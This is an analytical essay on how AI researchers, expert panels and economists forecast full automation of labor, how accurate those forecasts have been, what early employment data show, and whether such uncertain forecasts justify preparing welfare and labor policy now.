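# Do AI researchers' forecasts of full labor automation justify preparing policy now?

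## What AI researchers forecast, and how accurate they have been

Since 2016 the research group AI Impacts has asked AI researchers when machines could do every job better and more cheaply than people. The answers range from a few years to never. Governments have to decide whether these forecasts are reason enough to start changing welfare, education and tax policy now.

The forecasts come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), with published results for 2016, 2022 and 2023. In October 2025, Katja Grace, who leads the survey, wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that results from a fourth round, which she called the 2024 survey, were "coming soon".

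Respondents get one of two versions of the main question. Some forecast high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and ...". Others forecast full automation of labor (FAOL), when people could build machines to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions exclude work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury. Both versions also include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", so a respondent who thinks machines could replace every nurse by 2060, but that hospitals will keep hiring nurses until 2100, should answer 2060.

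For the 2023 round, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, wrote to everyone they could find an address for who had published in the previous year at six leading AI venues, five of them conferences and one a journal. They offered $50 and kept the invitation vague, so that it would not mainly attract people with strong views. They heard from 2,778 people, 15% of those they reached. Chance decided who saw which questions: 1,714 people answered on HLMI and 774 on FAOL. These are the years in which the combined forecasts reach a 10% and a 50% chance:

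| Milestone | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 10% chance | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| HLMI, 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| FAOL, 10% chance | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| FAOL, 50% chance | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

(The journal version, which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published under the same title in 2025, has 2136 in place of 2138.)

The date in the last row moved 26 years later between 2016 and 2022, then 48 years earlier over the fourteen months in which ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released. Small samples may explain some of this movement, since only 97 people answered the FAOL question in 2016 and 202 in 2022. But the drop from 2022 to 2023 was statistically significant in the half of the sample where Grace and colleagues tested it.

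### From three answers to one curve

Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability, rather than a full probability curve, in one of two formats. In the fixed-probabilities format, people state how many years it will take until the chance reaches 10%, 50% and 90%. In the fixed-years format, they state the chance within 10, 20 and 50 years. For HLMI, the longest period is 40 years instead of 50 because of a mistake in the first survey, which the organisers kept for consistency.

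AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) has the recipe for turning these into what the group calls an aggregate forecast. The analysts first fit a gamma distribution to each person's three points. Its cumulative curve F(t) starts at 0 today and climbs towards 1 in the far future, and two adjustable numbers set how soon and how steeply it climbs. The analysts choose the two numbers that make the squared gaps between the curve and the person's three probabilities as small as possible. Then, for each future year t, they take the plain average over all n people:

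P(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

The 50% year is the year in which P(t) reaches 0.5.

A curve with two adjustable numbers usually cannot pass through three points, so some of the fits are bad. In one example from *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), a respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gives 99.98%. The combined forecast barely changed when Adamczewski used more flexible curves that pass through every point.

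Extrapolation is a bigger problem. About half of the FAOL respondents gave no opinion on anything later than 2073, so their contribution to the 2116 figure depends on how a gamma curve continues past the last point they supplied. Every such curve eventually approaches a probability of 1, so the method treats people who doubt that full automation will ever happen as if they expect it very late. Where people wrote "never", the analysts entered 100 million years. In Adamczewski's reconstruction, the same procedure puts the 80% year for FAOL at 2843, which shouldn't be read as the respondents' view about the twenty-ninth century.

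The 10% chance by 2037 combines very different views. Most respondents thought full automation of labor (FAOL) by the late 2030s was close to impossible, but a few thought it quite likely. In the fixed-years format, the median respondent gave FAOL a 0% chance within 10 years and 2% within 20. The averages were higher, at 6% and 12%, because a minority gave high probabilities.

### Tasks against occupations

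On a plain reading, HLMI and FAOL are nearly the same event. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, or one large task, so machines that can do every task ought to be able to do every occupation. Yet in all three surveys the 50% date for FAOL came more than sixty years after the one for HLMI. Grace and colleagues call this surprising and write that they do not know the cause. They offer several candidates:

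- Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science continues without major disruption, so FAOL respondents may have allowed for some catastrophe.
- FAOL respondents first had to date the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and to name an occupation likely to be among the last. Dwelling on hard cases may push dates back.
- People may picture hands and bodies when they read "occupation", and something on a screen when they read "task".
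- People may have ignored the instruction and forecast when employers will actually have automated everything.

The first explanation looks weakest, because respondents would have to think disaster very likely for it to move the median by seven decades. The data cannot settle much beyond that, because the organisers put the two questions to different people. A related possibility is that respondents took "task" to mean something narrow and well specified, which leaves out the vaguer responsibilities that fill most jobs.

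The survey defines both HLMI and FAOL by what machines are able to do, so neither date is a forecast of employment. Some readers mistakenly take HLMI as the date when machines become able to do the work and FAOL as the date when employers finish handing it over.

There are other signs that respondents were not working from one consistent picture. The combined 2023 answers put even odds on HLMI in 2047, and even odds on AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics in about 2050. Machines that beat people at every task would, it seems, need three more years for one of the tasks. (Different people answered the two questions, and such a problem might have been beyond humans as well, so the contradiction is not strict.)

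The forecasts also depend on whether the question fixes the years or the probabilities. For HLMI, the 50% date was 17 years away in the fixed-probabilities format and 34 years away in the fixed-years format. For FAOL, Adamczewski's raw medians in the fixed-probabilities format are 40 years to a 10% chance, 70 years to a 50% chance and 100 years to a 90% chance. In the fixed-years format, the median respondent gave only a 10% chance within 50 years. A journalist could therefore report either that researchers expect full automation in 2093 or that they give it a 10% chance by 2073. Individual answers vary far more than this. For the 50% date, the 15th percentile was 20 years and the 85th was 200.

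Adamczewski proposes treating HLMI and FAOL as the same question, pooling the answers, and taking the median across people instead of the mean. This gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The pooled curve is a simpler summary than two curves seventy years apart, and it avoids quoting only the HLMI date, which Adamczewski finds has had far more publicity. But he has only moderate confidence in the pooling and "very low" confidence that the median improves on the mean. If people meant different things by the two questions, the pooled curve doesn't forecast either one. A median is also less informative for FAOL, because the fitted probabilities for 2080 and 2100 form one cluster near zero and another near one, with little in between.

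Grace and colleagues also estimated timelines in a third way. They asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own field of AI had covered since they joined it, then extrapolated that rate. The median projection was 19 years, which is close to the HLMI forecast (24 years) and far from the FAOL forecast (93 years). However, reaching human-level performance in one field of AI is less demanding than achieving either HLMI or FAOL.

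### The record on nearer milestones

A forecast for 2116 can't be checked yet, but the 2016 survey also covered 32 narrower milestones, such as folding laundry or winning the World Series of Poker, and the forecast dates for some of those have passed. Levermore (2023) judged that 10 of the milestones had happened by February 2023, and estimated that the researchers' median forecasts implied about 9.

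He also computed a Brier score, the standard measure of accuracy for probabilities. It is the average of (p − o)² over all events, where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21. They had the general pace about right, since their score would have worsened to about 0.27 if they had put every milestone 1.5 times further away, and to 0.29 if they had put every milestone nearer by the same factor.

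Still, a score of 0.21 is modest. Someone who knew in 2016 that 10 of the 32 milestones would be met, but not which ones, could have scored the same by giving each a 31% chance. But Levermore found that shuffling the forecasts among the milestones worsened the score to 0.31, which suggests that the researchers had some sense of what would come first, though he tried only one shuffle. His rounding method also made the forecasts look somewhat worse than they were, and his judgments of which milestones had been met were partly subjective. He thought the true count could be anywhere from 7 to 15. AI had progressed faster than the researchers expected in writing text and code, and more slowly in games and robotics.

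In mathematics the errors have since become much larger. The 2023 respondents gave AI a 50% chance of routinely and autonomously proving theorems fit for top journals within 22 years, by 2045. They gave it the same chance of solving a long-standing open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, within 27 years, by 2050. Among people who answered in the fixed-probabilities format, the average date for proving theorems moved by only about a month between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, even though ChatGPT was released in between.

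On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem about the distribution of prime numbers. He had worked with the company's model Claude, Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

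The proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Claude and Levent Alpöge does not strictly meet the survey's milestone, which requires AI to solve the problem "without more input from humans". Alpöge guided the approach until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The theorem-proving milestone is also strict, since the AI must work routinely and come up with the theorems itself. A forecast with its midpoint in 2050 also leaves some probability for 2026, so a single event cannot refute it. Yet the researchers' middle estimate was 27 years and something very close to the milestone took three, so Alpöge's help is a poor reason to keep trusting the 2050 date.

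### The 2026 expert panel

A newer source is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in 2025. It collects monthly forecasts from AI scientists, economists, people in industry and policy, members of the public, and superforecasters, who have a measured record of unusually accurate predictions. Its experts also expected slower progress in mathematics than has occurred. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040, and the Riemann proof clearly meets that description.

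In April and May 2026 the panel forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each primarily non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. This is much easier to achieve than FAOL because it excludes plumbing, surgery and most of nursing, and allows the machine to cost more than the person.

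The median expert thought it 80% likely that a majority of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median date was 2047. Press accounts tend to omit the assumption that the panel will agree before 2100, but accounting for it lowers the experts' chance of AGI by 2050 from 50% to roughly 40%.

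The phrase about what panelists will agree on is also awkward, because respondents have to predict other people's opinions. Commenters on *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's launch post, objected to a similar question. The institute had reported the answers as probabilities of a scenario, and it changed its report to give the share of panelists that respondents expected to choose that scenario.

The panel's short-range forecasts quickly became outdated. One was about the time horizon measured by the evaluation group METR, which is the length of software task, in hours of a human expert's time, that a model completes 80% of the time. The time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, with the survey still open, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

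Forecasts from an earlier wave, in November and December 2025, were less accurate. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the median expert forecast a top score of 14% in 2026 on a set of very hard programming problems, rising to 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 solved just five, but it did so about five years earlier than the median expert forecast.

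Not every group of forecasters has consistently underestimated AI progress. The research group Epoch AI scored 421 people on predictions they made at the start of 2025 about AI at the end of that year. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. They overestimated the score on one software benchmark (88% forecast, 81% actual) and greatly underestimated it on a cybersecurity benchmark (62% forecast, 82% actual). Their worst miss was on the combined annualized revenue of three leading AI companies, which they expected to reach $16 billion but which reached $30.4 billion. The forecasters were mostly readers of an AI forecasting newsletter, half of whom expected HLMI by 2030, so they were not typical of the field.

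### What the misses say about the distant dates

The errors on mathematics and coding bear directly on the FAOL date. When Grace and colleagues asked for an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable, the most common category of answer was "Computer and Mathematical", with 91 replies, followed by the sciences with 77. Many respondents therefore expected their own kind of work to be among the last automated. AI has since beaten the forecasts by the widest margins in those areas, so the 2116 date, which relies on those expectations, should be earlier.

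The 2023 sample also underrepresented researchers in industry, who are nearest to the newest systems and were only 61% as likely to respond as the average person invited. It is hard to know how much difference that makes, but opinion inside at least one leading company is far from the survey's. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of Anthropic's employees think AI could handle at least 80% of their present job by 2030, while only 5% of US workers think the same about their own. Anthropic's employees see the models early, but they also chose to work there and mostly do the kind of work that AI is best at.

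However, FAOL arrives only when the slowest occupation can be automated, and surprises in the fastest areas are weak evidence about the slowest. A computer can check a proof or run a program, but not check whether a house has been rewired correctly. The 2023 respondents expected it to take 17 years before AI had an even chance of doing that wiring, and Levermore found that progress in robotics, among other areas, was behind the 2016 forecasts.

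Accuracy on short-range questions also doesn't show whose long-range forecasts to believe. In Epoch AI's scoring, people who expected HLMI by 2030 did about as well on the 2025 questions as people who expected it later. The two groups can agree on next year's benchmark scores and still disagree by decades about HLMI, because they disagree about how much a benchmark resembles a job. So the misses are a good reason to move forecasts for computer-based work earlier, perhaps by a lot, but they do little to narrow the range of plausible dates for manual work.

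## From what machines can do to whether people keep their jobs

Several things must happen before a machine that can do a job puts someone out of work. A machine replaces a worker only if it is cheaper, counting every cost, and the employer installs it. Even then the employer may keep everyone, because lower prices bring in more customers. People who lose their jobs may find others, doing tasks that did not exist before or work that customers want a human to do.

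### Cost and adoption

AI can already do a lot of written work. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, asked experienced workers to grade AI answers to more than 6,000 tasks from the US government's catalogue of job tasks. Across 41 models, the graders judged 60% of the answers good enough to use without edits, and 27% better than an average worker's. If the recent trend continues, the best models will give usable answers 88% to 97% of the time by 2030. These aren't percentages of all work, because the sample includes only tasks with a written part where GPT-4 estimated that a language model would cut the time needed by at least 10%.

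A 90% success rate also doesn't let an employer cut 90% of the wage bill, because someone has to find the 10% of tasks the model got wrong. Tawil (2026) points out in *The AI Labor Debate* that a person may have to check all of a model's work even if it is right 99% of the time. If checking takes 20 minutes for a task that used to take an hour, the employer still pays for a third of the labor, even if the model is free.

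Adoption could take much longer than either of these obstacles suggests. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect large economic effects to take decades, as they argue in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay Tawil discusses. On this view, AI resembles electricity, which factories took more than forty years to use fully because owners had to redesign the factory floor. Companies today keep their data in old, incompatible systems. Licensing rules in medicine, law and finance restrict what software may do, and it is often unclear who is liable when software makes a mistake. Narayanan and Kapoor also found that models became only modestly more reliable during nearly two years of rapid progress in what they can do.

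The economist Anton Korinek and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, think AI differs from earlier machines. Amodei argues that those machines improved over decades, affected particular sectors and left people clear roles, such as loading the raw materials. He says AI has improved within a few years and threatens junior staff in many fields at once, and that developers are quickly fixing its weaknesses. New companies built around AI could also take business from companies that are slow to adopt it. Amodei thinks AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years.

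Even if he is right about how quickly AI will improve, his dates depend on employers moving about as fast as the laboratories, and a better model doesn't change a licensing law. AI use is spreading faster than electricity did. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) cites surveys showing that close to half of US workers use it. But a worker who asks a chatbot for help still has a job, and eliminating that job would require the employer to reorganize much more.

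### How automation can cut or raise employment

Economists usually analyze what happens after adoption with the task model of Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. It treats production as a range of tasks, which we can place on a line from N − 1 to N. Machines do the tasks below some point I, and people do the rest. In the simplest version, where every task takes an equal share of spending, total wages are:

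total wages = (N − I) × Y

Here Y is the value of everything the economy produces. Automation raises I, which lowers the share of income that goes to workers. It also makes production cheaper, which raises Y. If the workers' share drops from 0.6 to 0.5, total wages fall unless output grows by at least a fifth. New tasks for people raise N and push the share back up. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) call this the reinstatement effect in *Automation and New Tasks*. They attribute the slow growth of US employment over the previous three decades to faster displacement, weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth.

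A made-up translation firm shows how the same software can cut or raise employment. The firm translates 1,000 contracts a week. Each contract involves four one-hour tasks at $50 an hour, so it costs $200. The work employs 100 people for 40 hours each. Software then takes over two of the four tasks at $10 per task. The cost per contract falls to $120, and the firm lowers its price to match.

The result depends on the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly sales respond to price. With an elasticity of e, the firm now sells 1,000 × (200/120)^e contracts:

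| | Before | After, elasticity 0.5 | After, elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts a week | 1,000 | 1,291 | 2,778 |
| Hours of human work | 4,000 | 2,582 | 5,556 |
| Jobs | 100 | 65 | 139 |

Each contract now needs half as much human work, so sales have to double to save every job. That takes an elasticity of about 1.36.

*Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) reports the same pattern in a simulated labor market with AI workers. Unemployment rose by 7.2 percentage points with an elasticity of 1.5, but by only 0.7 points with an elasticity of 4, although AI ended up doing about a third of the work in both cases. An elasticity of 4 is plausible for a single firm, which can take customers from its rivals, but much less so for a whole industry. Similarly, Tawil cites a study in which Finnish firms that adopted industrial automation between 1994 and 2018 increased employment by 23%, but some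 of those jobs may have come from competitors.

### When new jobs stop making up the loss

Whether people keep their jobs has historically depended in large part on new kinds of work. Tawil notes that 60% of US jobs in 2018 were in occupations that did not exist in 1940. In the case where the translation firm shrank to 65 people, suppose its customers start paying separately for a new legal check that takes a person an hour per contract. That adds 1,291 hours of work, or 32 jobs, and brings the firm back to 97 people.

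But if software can also do the legal check for $10, the firm has no reason to hire anyone for it. The argument that new jobs will replace old ones fails when machines can do the new tasks more cheaply than people. FAOL includes newly invented occupations, so past job creation is no longer a reason for confidence once FAOL arrives.

One objection is that people can keep working even when machines are better at everything. If computing power is scarce, it makes sense to use machines where their advantage is greatest and leave the rest to people. This principle, comparative advantage, is a good reason to think some work would remain, but not that it would pay enough to live on, because no employer will pay a person much more than a machine costs for the same result. In Korinek's model of such an economy, output grows by more than 18% a year while wages collapse unless governments redistribute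 income.

The main exception is jobs that people want a human to do, so therapists and judges may keep their work. As machine-made goods become cheap, people may also spend more on such services. Nobody knows how many workers these services could employ, and customers would need some source of income to pay for them.

### What economists expect

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) tried to separate what people believe about AI from what they believe about the economy. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average. Respondents gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, then forecast the economy both overall and under each scenario.

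In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can work in any home or factory. The scenarios describe what machines can do rather than how widely they are used, and an ability counts only if a machine can perform it as cheaply and reliably as a human. On average, economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance, the moderate one 47%, and the slow one 39%.

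The main employment measure was the labor force participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. If AI progress is rapid, the median economist expects the rate to fall from 62.6% in 2025 to 59.1% in 2030 and 55% in 2050. Economists attribute about half of the fall by 2050, or around 10 million jobs, to AI. The Congressional Budget Office projects about 62.2% for 2050.

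This would be a large change, but most adults would still be in the labor force twenty years after machines had overtaken people at most tasks. The reasons economists gave for their GDP forecasts, summarized in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, are close to the slow-diffusion view. Some expected human labor to remain a bottleneck in certain sectors, or noted that electricity and computers took decades to raise productivity. Others thought that shortages of power and chips would limit growth, or that aging populations and political conflict would offset the gains. Some doubted that a rich country could sustain double-digit growth, since none has.

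The economists may not have taken the scenario seriously enough. If robots can work in any factory as cheaply as people by 2030, twenty years seems long enough for most factories to buy them. But the scenario stops short of FAOL, and the economists were far from certain. Their 80% range for participation in 2050 ran from 45.5% to 61%. The sample is also small. Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts of all kinds, but the sample included only 69 economists, and only two of those came from the group selected as well known.

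Their analysis of the disagreement matters more for policy than any single forecast. The experts disagreed mainly about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive. Better forecasts of HLMI or FAOL would therefore not settle most of the dispute over employment.

### Earlier predictions of mass unemployment

In March 1964 a group that included the chemist Linus Pauling sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum called *The Triple Revolution*, warning that computers and automated machinery would produce almost unlimited output with less and less human labor. US unemployment fell from an average of 5.2% that year to 3.5% in 1969, partly because of a tax cut and spending on the Vietnam War. A national commission on automation gave a better diagnosis in 1966, concluding that technology eliminates particular jobs but the overall level of unemployment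 depends mostly on total demand in the economy.

In the best-known modern estimate, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne at Oxford found in 2013 that 47% of US jobs were at high risk of computerization. They and a group of machine-learning researchers labeled 70 occupations as automatable or not, and an algorithm extended those judgments to 702 occupations. The 47% is the share of workers in occupations with at least a 70% probability of being technically automatable, perhaps within a decade or two. Frey and Osborne did not estimate how many jobs employers would automate. US payrolls grew from about 136 million in 2013 to about 156 million in 2023, which contradicts the popular reading of the 47% as a forecast of job losses but does not disprove the estimate. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) notes that later studies of individual tasks, rather than whole occupations, often found lower risks.

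In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Demand for radiologists has since grown, according to Tawil. Reading scans is only part of a radiologist's job, and a hospital needs more than an accurate model to replace one.

These cases are a good reason to distrust anyone who infers an unemployment rate directly from what machines can do. They are weaker evidence about FAOL, because in every case people could still do many tasks more cheaply than machines. Severe local losses can also occur while total employment stays stable. Wages and employment in hand-weaving fell sharply after the mechanized loom spread, and many thousands of artisans lost their work.

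### The evidence since ChatGPT

So far, the United States shows no sign of mass job loss. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use records from the payroll company ADP for a fixed set of firms that together have between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees. In their August 2026 revision, total employment at these firms was about 6% higher in June 2026 than in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. In the 20% of occupations most exposed to AI, employment was about 4% higher.

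Young workers are the exception. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew about 10% in the other three fifths. Employment in the exposed group is thus 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Around half of this widely quoted gap comes from growth in the other occupations. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Firms mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing more, and the declines are largest where people use AI to replace tasks rather than to help with them.

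Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they control for education, some of it predates ChatGPT, and it is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. But the gap kept widening through mid-2026, long after interest rates had peaked, and it persists when they leave out technology firms.

Kaymak (2026) reports similar evidence in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, published by the Cleveland Fed in November. Since late 2022, unemployment has risen more in occupations exposed to AI, especially among young workers. They are taking longer to find new jobs, but they are not leaving or losing jobs any faster.

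Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no such change for new graduates. They used a national household survey to compare June, July and August 2026 with the same months in the previous four years. Unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 did not spike, and it did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. The result held when they included people who wanted a job but weren't actively looking.

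These findings can all be true, because the studies measure different things:

- Fairlie and Wu average over all recent graduates. If fewer become programmers and more become teachers, employment falls in an exposed occupation while graduate unemployment stays the same.
- Their comparison years are mostly after ChatGPT's release. A slow decline since 2022 would already be present in those years, so 2026 needn't stand out.
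- ADP's records cover far more people than the household survey, which makes small changes easier to detect. But the sample contains too many large firms and exposed occupations to represent the whole country.

Young workers' difficulties also have rival explanations. The Associated Press reported in *Young and unemployed?* (2026) that a New York Fed study found remote work to be the main explanation, because it makes firms reluctant to hire inexperienced staff. Fairlie and Wu also found some link with remote work, although Brynjolfsson and colleagues still see the gap after controlling for it. Borovičková and Macaluso of the Richmond Fed concluded in *Aggregate or Structural?* (2026) that AI exposure was an important but not dominant factor in the fall in job finding, since less-exposed workers accounted for about half of the fall. Danish researchers found a similar decline among young workers,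 but it was not strongly linked to whether their employers had adopted generative AI.

I would read these results differently if exposed workers of all ages were losing jobs, so it is useful to track job losses by age. At present, AI is plausibly contributing to a hiring problem for young people, but how much is unclear.

### Exposure and predicted losses

International organizations have published several much larger numbers, but most of them measure exposure, meaning how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up. The International Monetary Fund's *Gen-AI* (2024) and the International Labour Organization's *Generative AI and Jobs* (2025) both measure this, and the OECD's *Employment Outlook 2023* has a similar measure that covers all automation technologies. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), a review whose authors include three ILO economists, warns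 that such measures leave out the economic, legal and social factors that decide adoption. The World Economic Forum's *Future of Jobs Report 2025* does predict job losses, based on a survey of employers.

| Source | Exposure | Predicted job losses |
|---|---|---|
| IMF | About 40% of jobs worldwide, 60% in advanced economies | None given |
| OECD | 27% of jobs in member countries are in the occupations at highest risk | None given |
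| ILO | 25% of jobs worldwide, with 3.3% in the highest category | None given |
| del Rio-Chanona and colleagues | High exposure for 5.5% of jobs in rich countries, 0.4% in poor ones | None given |
| World Economic Forum | None given | 92 million by 2030 from all causes, against 170 million new jobs |
| Karger and colleagues | None given | About 10 million in the US by 2050 due to AI, if progress is rapid |

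The exposure figures range from 0.4% to 60% largely because they cover different countries and set different thresholds. The IMF expected about half of the exposed jobs in advanced economies to benefit from AI, so even its 60% figure is not an upper estimate of harm. The World Economic Forum attributed only 9 million of its 92 million projected job losses to AI and information processing, which it also expected to create 11 million jobs. Most of the losses have other causes, such as the shift to green energy and aging populations.

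## Whether an unreliable forecast can justify preparing

Nobody can say with much confidence when machines will be able to do every job, or how many people will lose their jobs if that happens. Some critics conclude that governments should ignore the forecasts, while others think the uncertainty is a reason to prepare.

### The case against using the forecasts

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to change the economy over decades, have made a detailed case for ignoring such forecasts. Their essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), is about the risk of human extinction from AI, so its arguments need checking before being applied to forecasts about jobs.

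They argue that a forecaster can persuade a skeptic in only three ways:

- **Past cases.** An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, who form what statisticians call a reference class.
- **Theory.** Scientists can estimate the chance of a catastrophic asteroid impact because physics connects it to the thousands of small impacts on record.
- **A track record.** People may trust a forecaster who has often been right about similar questions, even without an explanation.

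None of these works for extinction caused by AI. It has never happened, nobody has a tested model of it, and skill at predicting elections may not transfer to it. The estimates also differ widely. In a 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, even after participants had spent months trying to persuade each other.

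Track records are especially unhelpful for very rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who is equally good but never goes below 1%. They calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the first would get the better Brier score. They also argue that governments owe an explanation to the people who pay for a policy, and that a guessed number doesn't provide one.

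Labor forecasts do somewhat better on all three counts. Economists can compare AI with looms, electricity and computers, although none of those could do every job. The task model describes what happens to wages once machines can do more, but it can't predict when they will. AI researchers also have a track record, since the dates for some of their 2016 forecasts have passed.

The difficulty of checking forecasts of rare events also mostly doesn't apply here, because the probabilities are larger. If a forecaster kept giving a 12% chance to events whose true chance was 6%, about 170 forecasts would usually be enough to reveal the error, but nobody has a record of that many twenty-year forecasts about AI.

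Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree. They think people can usefully forecast AI milestones and economic effects, and that forecasts need less justification when they support "preparing for potential economic disruption". But they want policymakers to ignore surveys that simply add up researchers' answers, and they criticize the AI Impacts survey because people who chose to respond may differ from those who did not.

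The survey still has some value. When informed people's answers range from a few years to never, their combined date is a poor guide to timing, but their disagreement is decent evidence that nobody can rule out an early date.

Forecasters reply more generally that a government that refuses to state a probability still acts on one. A government that plans pensions around the Congressional Budget Office's projection, in which labor force participation barely falls by 2050, is treating mass automation as very unlikely without having to defend that judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar judgment when they write that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. A reader commented under their essay that uncertainty should make them less confident about that too. The forecasters' reply is correct, but it shows only that a decision needs some estimate, and the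 survey's estimate could still be a bad one.

### Whether the forecasts are hype

The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna raise a different objection in their book *The AI Con* (2025). They argue that grand predictions about AI help companies sell products and attract investment, while drawing attention away from existing harms such as surveillance and worse working conditions. They also doubt that the technology is very useful, telling readers in a line Tawil quotes that "it's not going to make your job easier".

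The surveyed researchers' forecast of 2116 for full automation of labor (FAOL) seems too late to be an attempt to sell AI. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that people become AI researchers partly because they believe AI will change the world, but that bias should make their forecasts earlier.

Hype can still affect which numbers the public hears. The survey's date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is much earlier than its date for full labor automation, and has had far more publicity. The charge of hype also fits executives better than researchers, because executives have products to sell. But a commercial motive is a reason to look for independent evidence, and doesn't show that the forecast is wrong.

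Whether preparation distracts from present harms depends on the policy. Faster unemployment payments would help someone who loses a call-center job this year, but a commission on how people should live after all work has ended would not.

### When acting early is worth the cost

A government can use a rough forecast if it only needs to know whether the probability is above some threshold. Acting early pays when:

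p × q × s × L + b > C

- p is the chance that full automation becomes feasible in the period.
- q is the chance that it then causes mass job loss.
- s is the share of the loss that only early action can prevent.
- L is the size of the loss.
- b is the benefit the measure brings even if automation never comes.
- C is what the measure costs.

Let L be 100, so that a cost of 1 means 1% of the loss. For illustration, let q be 0.5, s be 0.2 and b be 0. Adamczewski lists the survey's raw answers about the next 20 years, and we can use the mean answer for FAOL, 0.123, as p. A measure is then worth starting only if it costs no more than 0.123 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 100, or about 1.2.

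| Answer used for p | Chance within 20 years | Highest cost worth paying |
|---|---|---|
| FAOL, median | 2% | 0.2 |
| FAOL, mean | 12.3% | 1.2 |
| HLMI, median | 30% | 3.0 |
| HLMI, mean | 34.7% | 3.5 |

If we use the mean answers, the survey's wording changes the decision only for measures that cost between 1.2 and 3.5. A measure that costs 1 is worth starting under either wording, and one that costs 5 is not worth starting under either. The mean is a better choice than the median here if we think each respondent is equally likely to be right, because the median doesn't reflect how high the minority's probabilities are.

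The two means differ by a factor of about 2.8, which is small compared with the uncertainty about the other quantities. A slow-diffusion economist might set q at 0.1 and Amodei might set it at 0.9, a factor of nine. Nobody has good evidence about s. So after a certain point, studying what automation does to employment and how long policies take to set up is more useful than running another survey about when automation will arrive.

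The case for preparing also doesn't require FAOL. Machines that could do only 80% of jobs might still cause mass unemployment, which is a reason to use a higher p than the FAOL answers suggest.

We can rearrange the formula to find the lowest probability at which a measure is worth starting:

p > (C − b) / (q × s × L)

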